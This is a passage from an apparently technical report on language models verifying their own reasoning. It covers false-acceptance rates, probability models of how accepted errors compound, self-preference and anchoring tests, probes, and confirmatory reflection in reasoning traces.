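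Newer models do well on ProcessBench. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it passes a correct one. Sun and colleagues report 84.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, both in thinking mode. Turning thinking off lowered Gemini's score by one point and GPT-5.5's by more than seven, which is a good reason to test in the mode the deployed system uses. On Sun and colleagues' own science and logic problems, the two models averaged only 64.4 and 58.9 with thinking on.

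The acceptance rate also depended on the type of error. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 accepted about two-thirds of the calculation errors it reached on those problems, but only 18% of the steps that contradicted given facts. RLoT's polynomial failure was an algebra error, so an overall acceptance rate could badly understate the risk for a system that does a lot of algebra.

The problems in ProcessBench have also been public for years, so a model may remember the solutions. Wang and colleagues instead used Hard2Verify, which has recent problems and longer solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote those solutions, and 42% of the steps are faulty. The table gives results for single models with reasoning effort set to high. The rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy, and they include inherited errors, which the models were prompted to mark.

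| Model | Faulty steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.5% | 9.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.7% | 6.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 65.5% | 4.9% |

The models that accepted more faulty steps generally rejected fewer correct ones, so part of the difference between them is how readily they reject steps, whether faulty or correct. This doesn't explain all of the difference, since GPT-5.4 had the best balanced accuracy by a wide margin.

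The old figures therefore no longer describe the best models. GPT-4.1's 86% false-acceptance rate would be far above the norm for a frontier model in 2026. But these 2026 models still accepted between a sixth and two-thirds of the faulty steps in difficult proofs. Progress has also not been steady. With Pandit and colleagues' original prompt, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8 in 2025, and GPT-5.4 had 85.3 in 2026. Models released since then may do better.

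Gupta and Joshi's survey covers a wider range of verifiers, most of which judge final answers rather than steps. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a program that compared answers using fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. But language models don't always accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. In another study, a trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

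One study in the survey found that a verifier working without reference answers accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% of those from a stronger one. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain can be harder to spot. A false-acceptance rate therefore applies only to the generator and verifier it was measured on. In self-evaluation, a model upgrade changes both, so the team has to measure the rate again on the new model's own steps.

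## Calculating the effect on decisions and final answers

A simple probability model can use a verifier's measured false-acceptance rate to estimate the chance that an accepted step is faulty and the chance that a whole solution contains no accepted errors. In the example below, cutting the false-acceptance rate from 50% to 20% raises the chance of a solution with no accepted errors from 66% to 85%. Real systems usually gain less, partly because they often fail to repair the errors they catch.

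### What one verdict tells the controller

The model needs three inputs: the chance $e$ that a step is faulty, the false-acceptance rate $a$, and the false-rejection rate $b$. The verifier accepts a faulty step with probability $ea$ and a correct one with probability $(1-e)(1-b)$. The chance that an accepted step is faulty is therefore

$$\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-b)}$$

Suppose $e=0.10$, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.05$. Out of 1,000 steps, 100 are faulty and 50 of those pass. The other 900 are correct and 855 of those pass. The controller receives 905 "correct" verdicts, of which 50, or 5.5%, are wrong. If $a$ falls to 0.2, 20 out of 875 "correct" verdicts are wrong, or 2.3%.

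With the same numbers and $a=0.5$, the controller receives 95 "faulty" verdicts, 45 of them for correct steps. A rule that always refines a rejected step would therefore waste almost half of its refinements. On easier problems, where only 2% of steps are faulty, the same verifier would reject 10 faulty steps and 49 correct ones, so 83% of the refinements would be unnecessary.

### From one step to a whole solution

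Assume that the system repairs every faulty step it rejects and never damages a correct one. An error then stays in the prefix only if a step is faulty and the verifier accepts it, which has probability $ea$. If the steps are also independent, the chance that $n$ steps contain no accepted error is

$$(1-ea)^n$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same law for reasoning without checks, with the plain error rate in place of $ea$. The table keeps $e=0.10$ and $b=0.05$.

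| False-acceptance rate | Accepted steps that are faulty | No accepted error in 8 steps | No accepted error in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 10% | 43% | 12% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 66% | 36% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 85% | 67% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 96% | 90% |

A verifier that is good enough for eight-step problems may be inadequate for twenty-step ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the audit. With the interval of 11% to 60% from the earlier ten-step example, the chance of getting through eight steps could be from 61% to 92%.

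The formula $(1-ea)^n$ omits the false-rejection rate, on the assumption that revising a correct step does no harm. In the example, an eight-step solution still has an average of $8 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.36$ unnecessary revisions. In RLoT, each revision would use one of the five permitted actions.

An accepted error does not always lead to a wrong answer. If $C$ is the chance of no accepted error and $R$ is the chance of still reaching the right answer after one, final accuracy is roughly $C+(1-C)R$. With $R=0.3$, the two eight-step figures become 76% and 90%. Reducing $a$ from 0.5 to 0.2 then adds 13 percentage points to accuracy, compared with 19 if every accepted error led to a wrong answer.

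### How the assumptions bias the result

Perfect repair makes the model too optimistic. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a version without that assumption. Let $r$ be the chance that the system repairs a faulty step it has rejected, and $d$ the chance that an unnecessary revision damages a correct step. A step then ends up correct with probability

$$(1-e)(1-bd)+e(1-a)r$$

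With $r=1$ and $d=0$, this is again $1-ea$. With $r=0.75$ and $d=0.2$, the chance that all eight steps end up correct is only 55% when $a=0.5$ and 67% when $a=0.2$, so the better verifier now adds 12 points.

The repair rate of 0.75 comes from Dastidar's study of a commercial spreadsheet agent. The agent's verifier caught about 20% of the tasks that would have failed, and the agent fixed about 75% of those. Checking therefore corrected only about 15% of the failures, although no false alarm made a correct result wrong. The estimate comes from a vendor's test of its own product, is based on six corrected tasks, and applies to whole tasks rather than individual steps.

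Some systems discard a rejected step and write a new one until the verifier accepts it. In the first example, each step in the final solution then has a 5.5% chance of being faulty, and the chance that all eight are correct is 63%, slightly below the 66% for perfect repair.

Retrying whole answers can have a much lower ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that more attempts cannot reduce the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Now let $e$, $a$ and $b$ describe whole answers, and let $s=ea+(1-e)(1-b)$ be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. With up to $N$ attempts, the system returns a correct answer with probability

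$$\frac{(1-e)(1-b)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

If 70% of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the system succeeds 27% of the time with one attempt and 56% with ten. Further attempts add almost nothing. With a perfect verifier, ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

Assuming that accepted errors are independent and equally likely on every problem underestimates the average chance of avoiding them and overestimates the chance on hard problems. Suppose half the problems never produce an accepted error, and the other half produce one at 10% of steps. The average rate is 5% per step, which gives a 66% chance of getting through eight steps without an accepted error (0.95^8). The actual average is 72%, and the chance on the harder half is 43%.

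Assuming that retries are independent makes the estimated chance of success too high. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. Using the measured solve rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Repeated verdicts have the same weakness. Requiring two approvals would reduce a false-acceptance rate of 20% to 4% if the verdicts were independent. But verifiers often make the same mistakes, and Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

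The way an auditor measures $e$ can also bias the result. The formula $(1-ea)^n$ concerns only whether a first accepted error occurs, so the right value of $e$ is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct. An accepted error tends to produce more faulty steps after it, and including these inherited errors in $e$ makes the formula too pessimistic.

### What happened when RLoT's scores were corrupted

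The probability model doesn't describe how a particular controller responds to wrong scores. Hao and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of noise to RLoT's scores at run time, and the random-score test mentioned earlier was part of that experiment. The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of everyday knowledge.

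| State signal | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.87 | 44.64 | 79.04 | 72.18 |
| 30% noise | 92.27 | 43.75 | 71.32 | 69.11 |
| 50% noise | 91.74 | 34.82 | 68.41 | 64.99 |
| Random | 89.76 | 28.13 | 65.50 | 61.13 |
| No controller (direct answer) | 91.58 | 31.25 | 68.85 | 63.89 |

Average accuracy falls steadily as noise increases, but the pattern differs by benchmark. With 30% noise, accuracy falls by 7.7 points on StrategyQA and by 0.9 points on GPQA. The GPQA drop is only four questions out of 448, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on GPQA then falls by almost nine points between 30% and 50% noise. GSM8K accuracy changes little throughout, probably because the model already answers about 92% of the problems correctly without a controller.

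With random scores, RLoT does worse than direct answering on every benchmark, so its extra steps can be harmful when the controller picks them badly. But the experiment is a poor measure of the damage from false acceptance.

The artificial errors are probably mostly false rejections, whereas real errors are often false acceptances. If 100 of 1,000 steps are faulty and the verdicts start out accurate, flipping 30% of the verdicts at random creates 270 false rejections and 30 false acceptances. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models check their own answers to questions about medical images from five datasets. The false-acceptance rate was higher than the false-rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

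Random noise also falls equally on easy and hard steps, and it changes between runs, so RLoT's majority vote can remove some of its effect. A real false acceptance is more likely on a hard step and may recur in every run.

The noise also affects the five scores that don't concern correctness. A wrong score for closeness to the answer could make the controller stop too early, even if it had accurate information about which steps were faulty. Random scores can also form combinations that never appeared in the controller's training, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar inputs.

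The noise levels are also hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the scores are binary or have four values. Hao and colleagues say that 50% noise flips half of the scores. If the scores were binary, flipping each one with probability one half would make it random, and the "50% noise" and "Random" rows should match. Instead, the 50% row is higher on all three benchmarks, by 6.7 points on GPQA. This may be because the code replaces half of the scores with random values from the four options. A quarter of the replacements would then equal the original, and only 37.5% of the scores would change.

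The "Normal" row already includes the model's own mistakes, and no row uses perfect scores. So the experiment measures how much worse RLoT gets when its scores deteriorate, but not how much better scores would help.

A more informative test would start with steps that people have labelled. The tester would set both correctness scores to their true values, then mark a chosen share of the faulty steps as True, changing nothing else. Repeating this with several different shares would show how final accuracy depends on the false-acceptance rate.

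### What happens when the verdict goes back to the generator

RLoT sends its scores only to the controller. In other systems, the generator also receives the verdict, and a false acceptance can make it less likely to change a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues tested this kind of feedback loop with the same six models and five datasets, using 200 questions for each combination.

1. The model answers a question about an image.
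2. The same model, in a new context, judges the answer correct or incorrect and explains why.
3. The generator receives its previous answer, the verdict and the explanation, and writes a new answer.
4. The new answer goes back to step 2, until the verifier has judged five times.

Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. The paper describes these as results for the five datasets, but they are more likely ranges across models, because its detailed results imply that, on every dataset, the verifier falsely accepted an average of at most about 91% of initially wrong answers at any point. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%.

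The prompts suggest how an error persists. Suppose the model says that a lesion is in the left lung when it is in the right, and the verifier accepts this. The next prompt contains the answer "left lung", a verdict of "correct" and an argument for the left lung, all of which make the generator more likely to repeat the mistake. It contains no new information about the lesion. The next verifier doesn't see the earlier verdict, but it is the same model looking at the same image and answer, so it will probably approve again.

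Jin and colleagues also ran the loop with a more elaborate check by the same model and left the rest unchanged. The share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once fell from 87.67% to 42.72%. Final accuracy was 41.27%, almost the same as before the loop. Better verdicts prevented the decline in accuracy, but they didn't help the models answer many more questions correctly.

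Lock-in only partly explains the uncorrected answers. In a separate test, the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, and only about 8% of the new answers were right, so many of the errors in the loop would probably have remained without any verdict. The paper doesn't report a loop that asked for revisions without giving a verdict, which would show how much lock-in contributes.

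The wording of the revision prompt may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. The model is instructed to give "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, even when its answer is right and the verdict is favourable.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives an exact way to account for such a fall. If $p_0$ is the accuracy before revision, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects and $g$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

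$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p_0)c - p_0g$$

If $c$ in the medical loop was between 1.5% and 5.9%, the loop must have spoiled between about 8.5% and 15% of the initially right answers. The formula also shows why a revision can lower accuracy even when it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solutions. It corrected 40% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones. But it had started with 419 right answers and only 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

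More rounds don't necessarily improve accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if $c$ and $g$ stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches $c/(c+g)$ regardless of where it started. For example, if a loop corrects 1% of wrong answers ($c = 0.01$) and spoils 3% of right ones ($g = 0.03$) per round, accuracy would fall from 41.2% to about 38% after five rounds, close to the medical result, and would approach 25% with further rounds.

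The rates may not stay constant in practice. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that in text reasoning, verifiers became worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds. The loop kept revising the correct answers they rejected, and often made them wrong. A text-reasoning loop can therefore lose accuracy mainly through false rejection, while the medical loop also kept accepting wrong answers. To distinguish these failures, an engineer needs to record the verdict in every round and whether the answer was right before and after each revision.

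## Finding out why a model accepts its own mistakes

A high false-acceptance rate can have several causes, which need different repairs. The model may accept nearly everything, or it may have particular trouble with its own errors. It may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, or have the knowledge and not use it. An engineer can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time, such as who wrote the step or where it appears in the conversation. Most of the published tests use small open-weight models, so the test designs are more useful to other teams than the reported percentages.

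### Models that accept almost everything

The simplest test for general leniency compares how often a model accepts wrong answers and right ones. Before running the feedback loop described in the last section, Jin and colleagues had each of their six vision-language models judge its own answers once, in a new conversation. Averaged over models and datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 55%, which implies they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right.

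HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B accepted almost all of its answers, whether wrong (92%) or right (about 97%). Phi-4-Multimodal rejected over half of its wrong answers, but also over a third of its right ones.

A second test is whether the model accepts two incompatible answers to the same question. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which Phi-4 had accepted one answer but gave a different one when it solved the question from scratch. They then proposed that second answer. Phi-4 accepted both answers 73% of the time, and it accepted both "yes" and "no" for 63 of 68 yes-or-no questions. The rate would probably be lower on questions that Phi-4 answers consistently. This test needs no labelled data, so it is an easy first check for any system.

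Text models can also accept most of their own mistakes. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model accepted all 385 of its correct solutions to MATH-500 problems and 100 of its 115 wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter model accepted 70 of its 205 wrong solutions. The larger model's errors may have been harder to spot, so this doesn't prove that it is more lenient.

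Accepting meaningless text is clearer evidence of leniency, since such text contains no plausible argument. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases as answers. On average, o1 accepted 6.0% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%.

### Models that favour their own answers

To find out whether a model has special trouble with its own errors, an auditor must also have it judge other models' errors. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had produced, for a total of 122,364 judgements. Each model received the same prompt in a new conversation, and nothing in the prompt identified the model that wrote the answer.

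Raw acceptance rates could still mislead. Some verifiers accept more of everything, and some models make errors that every verifier finds plausible. A regression can separate these effects. In simplified form, if $p$ is the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v + g + d + s_v \cdot \text{own} + \text{question effects}$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's general leniency, $g$ is how plausible the generator's errors are to all verifiers, and $d$ is the effect of the dataset. The variable "own" is 1 if the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $s_v$ measures any extra tendency of the verifier to accept its own errors.

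The quantity $e^{s_v}$ is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, and all were statistically significant.

The odds ratio compares the odds of accepting an error, not the rates, so a ratio of 8.53 doesn't mean that a model accepts its own errors 8.53 times as often. If a verifier accepts half of other models' comparable errors (odds of 1), it would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 90% at 8.53. If it accepts 80% of other models' errors, the figures are 90% and 97%.

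Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to test whether models simply accept their own answers more often, right or wrong. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points. The difference was therefore 7.1 points larger for wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.0.

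The data show that models favour their own answers, but only weakly support the claim that this preference is stronger when the answers are wrong. Gemma-4 contributes a large part of that extra effect, which averages only 3.3 points across the other five models. For three of the six models, the preference was at least about as strong for right answers as for wrong ones.

A model can accept its own mistakes without recognising its own writing. It tends to write the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and because the same network checks the answer, it will probably assign it a high probability again. Style could also contribute, and the audit doesn't separate the two effects.

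Results from text reasoning are similar. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models on nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers from other models whose solutions resembled their own. Since this held between different models, shared ways of reasoning probably explain at least part of the effect.

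Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why a second check helps strong models so little. These models may have already checked their work while solving the problem, in which case the remaining errors are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from older families.

A small comparison by Pandit and colleagues shows why the regression has to allow for differences between generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of faulty steps in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been hard to find, rather than Gemini being blind to them. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 itself all found Claude's errors the easiest to catch.

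### Anchoring on an answer or repeating the error

Seeing a proposed answer may lead a model to generate reasons that support it, which psychologists call anchoring. Alternatively, the model may tend to reach the same wrong answer even when no one proposes it. To separate these causes, an auditor can hide the answer and have the model solve the problem again.

When Jin and colleagues did this for questions the models had answered wrongly, the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a second scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, the share was 75.7%. Another 16.0% of the new answers contained a different or unclear error, and the rest were right.

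So most of these errors would have occurred without anchoring. Anchoring could still make the model more likely to accept them, and Phi-4's approval of both "yes" and "no" suggests that it sometimes does. But hiding the answer from the verifier is a poor remedy. Average false acceptance ranged from 83% to 95% across the datasets when the system accepted answers that matched a fresh solution, compared with 68% to 76% when the verifier could see the answer. Seeing a wrong answer sometimes helped a model reject a mistake that it would otherwise have repeated.

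Another possible cause is that the verifier pays too little attention to the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar different image from the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question. If a verifier had accepted a right answer because of what the image showed, the swap should often overturn the verdict. In fact, 79.6% of correct acceptances survived the swap, as did 74.3% of false ones. (Their main text gives 70.4% and 66.4%, possibly because it averages differently, but the gap is similar.)

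This doesn't prove that the models ignored the images, because a similar image may show the same disease. But the images did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the verifier where to look didn't clearly help either. In a test with 194 cases, drawing a box around the relevant region reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points, but also reduced acceptance of right answers by 6.4 points.

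Giving models a fact that settled the question did help. In another test, five models judged claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of the image's centre, or above or below it. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate they needed, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Supplying a fact that settles the question is the idea behind MirageCheck, the more elaborate check that Jin and colleagues used when they reran their loop.

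The percentages probably don't apply to text reasoning. The models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images are unusually hard for them. In a comparison of five vision-language models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

The kind of task also matters. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking whether a lesion is in the left lung takes the same skill as answering the question. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in tests of knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The benefit from self-verification was small on all the tasks.

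Checking some mathematical steps, such as $3q = 24p-36$ in the polynomial example, means redoing the work, so they are more like the medical images than like Sudoku. It is worth hiding such a step and having the model write it again several times. If the same error recurs, a new prompt that only reduces anchoring is unlikely to help.

### Where the mistake appears in the conversation

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether this marking affects how well a model corrects an error. It puts the same wrong text either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. In one example, the text says that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected this error when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in the model's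 own reply.

The table shows how often, on average, 14 open-weight models without reasoning training went on to reach the right answer. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
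| Errors planted in grade-school solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Errors that language models made on harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot":

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The average blind spot, the share of accuracy models lost when the error moved into their own reply, was 64.5%. This doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their errors. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%, so the models could correct most of these errors but usually didn't without the added word.

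Training data may explain why models accept their own mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data for chat models. In five ordinary instruction datasets the median example had none, while two large collections of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170. A model trained only on polished answers gets few examples of a reply that makes a mistake and then corrects it. When Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 5,300 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

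The 64.5% figure comes from artificially inserted errors. To test natural errors, Tsui moved mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. For models of this size, the position of the text explains why a few natural errors go uncorrected, and many of the rest may come from a lack of knowledge. The benchmark also measures whether a model corrects an error as it continues writing, whereas RLoT prompts for a separate verdict.

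Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did measure verdicts. They had models write code patches for real software problems and rate each one from 0 to 10, and they ran tests to see which patches worked. They evaluated the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

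When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in one of the model's earlier turns, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The AUROC depended on the patch's position in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself.

The bias was strongest when a model rated a patch it had just written. It was weaker or absent for patches by other models, even in the same position. A team that tests its verifier only on other models' work could therefore miss most of the bias.

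Judging answers in a new conversation removes the effect of position but not a model's preference for its own answers, which Jin and colleagues found even though they used new conversations throughout.

### Internal signals that don't reach the verdict

A model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) may also contain information about an error that its verdict doesn't reflect. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether the reasoning is right.

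In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' solutions to competition problems. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.67 because it was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as for right ones (4.87). The probes were less accurate for most other models, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85 for the four others tested on new problems.

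A probe can perform well just by detecting which problems are hard. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's average error score was 0.39 for wrong attempts and 0.15 for right ones, so it was detecting more than difficulty. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.45.

Predicting that a solution will fail is also easier than finding the step where it goes wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that training a probe on final-answer labels doesn't identify the step that made the solution unrecoverable, which is the information a step-by-step controller needs.

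*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used a framework called AutoMeco to test signals of whether individual reasoning steps are correct. One signal was entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. High entropy suggests uncertainty. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, entropy predicted step correctness with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.72 on grade-school problems, but only 0.53 to 0.57 on the hardest set.

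These signals would be poor judges of a step's correctness by themselves. An entropy threshold that accepted 95% of the correct steps would also accept 78% to 93% of the faulty steps on grade-school problems and 91% to 99% on the hardest set. The step labels came from a process reward model instead of people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A signal that predicts errors may not help correct them. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. If the direction that separates right reasoning from wrong also controls the reasoning, steering along it should produce more right answers.

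*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) tested this in a 3-million-parameter model trained from scratch on arithmetic puzzles. The model combined numbers to reach a target and could backtrack from a dead end. A program checked whether the target was still reachable, so the labels were exact. By the end of a solution, probes predicted the final result with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering gave no consistent improvement. In one of the better tests on 256 puzzles, it corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong.

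Yuan and colleagues found much the same in larger models, where steering added at most four percentage points. They also used the probe to select the best of 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B. The selected answer was right for 62% of the problems, compared with 75% for a majority vote, although at least one attempt was right for 88%.

Steering can make a model more likely to recheck its work, however. Tsui calculated the average difference in a model's activations between errors in its own reply and the same errors in the user's message. When errors were planted in its own replies to grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time. Shifting its activations towards those for a user's message raised this to 25.8%, while shifting them in a random direction had no effect. The direction Tsui used concerns who appears to be speaking, not whether the reasoning is right.

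An engineer with access to the activations could therefore give a probe's score to the controller as an extra input, but shouldn't expect to fix the reasoning by amplifying the same signal.

### Matching the pattern to a cause

Several causes can operate in the same system, so the tests below should all use the same frozen, labelled steps.

| Test | Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare acceptance of correct and faulty steps from several models | The verifier accepts nearly all of them | General leniency |
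| Propose two incompatible answers in separate conversations | The verifier often accepts both | Leniency or anchoring on the proposed answer |
| Have several models judge one another's errors | One model's errors get past every verifier | Those errors are hard to spot |
| The same test, allowing for each verifier's leniency and each generator's errors | The verifier accepts its own errors more often | Shared beliefs or style |
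| Hide the faulty step and have the model write it again several times | The same error keeps returning | Missing knowledge or a systematic mistake |
| The same test | The model usually writes a correct step, but accepts the faulty one when it sees it | Anchoring |
| Move the step from the model's turn to a user's message in a new conversation | The model now rejects it | Position in the conversation |
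| Train a probe and compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem | The probe separates them much better than the verdicts do | Information that the verdict doesn't use |
| The same test | Neither the probe nor the verdicts separate them | Missing knowledge, or a signal too complex for the probe |

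## Reasoning models and agents that judge their own progress

Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, have no separate controller. In one stream of text, the model writes a result, writes something like "let me check", judges the result, and then continues, backtracks or answers. In the open-weight models researchers have studied, most checks confirm the model's existing answer, even when it is wrong. Checking does correct some mistakes, mainly on easier problems. Agents that operate software can similarly treat a subtask as finished when it isn't.

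### Finding the verdicts in a reasoning trace

RLoT's log has a score for every step and an action for every set of scores, but a reasoning model's log is only text, called a trace, so an auditor has to find the self-evaluations and actions in the prose. Suppose a model working on the Mark's garden problem reaches the wrong total of 22.5 flowers, writes "let me check", repeats the same addition, writes "yes, that's correct" and answers. The "yes" is the self-evaluation, and answering is the action.

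Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, start from the answers, which are easier to find than the verdicts.

1. Number the lines of the trace.
2. Have another language model list every line that states a candidate answer. It can do trivial arithmetic to put the answer in the required form, but it must not solve the problem or judge the answer.
3. Compare each candidate with the known answer, using a program.
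4. Classify the reflection between each candidate and the next by what happened to the answer.

People checked 426 candidates extracted in this way and judged 94% of them correct. The five possible types of reflection correspond roughly to the outcomes of an explicit verdict:

| Candidate before | Candidate after | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct acceptance |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | False acceptance |
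| Wrong | Right | The model corrected its error |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | The model changed its answer but didn't correct it |
| Right | Wrong | False rejection, which spoiled a right answer |

If the garden trace gives totals of 22.5, 22.5 and 35, the first reflection is a false acceptance and the second is a correction.

This method can miss a verdict that had no effect on the answer. A model that writes "something is off here" and then returns to the same wrong answer goes in the second row, even though it flagged a problem. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) labels the verdicts themselves, using a language model to classify whether each reflective step affirmed the reasoning before it. The labels were 80.6% accurate on 20 problems that people had also labelled. The hardest cases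 were steps that repeated a conclusion without a phrase such as "that's correct". An audit of false acceptance should record both the verdict and the change in the answer.

### How much reflection corrects

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning that they left a right answer right or repeated a wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first candidate answer took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. (The paper's detailed token counts imply a lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

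The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right and reflection could not improve them. The share of wrong first answers that the model went on to correct is more informative, and the table gives it for Qwen3-8B. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones lower this value.

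| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
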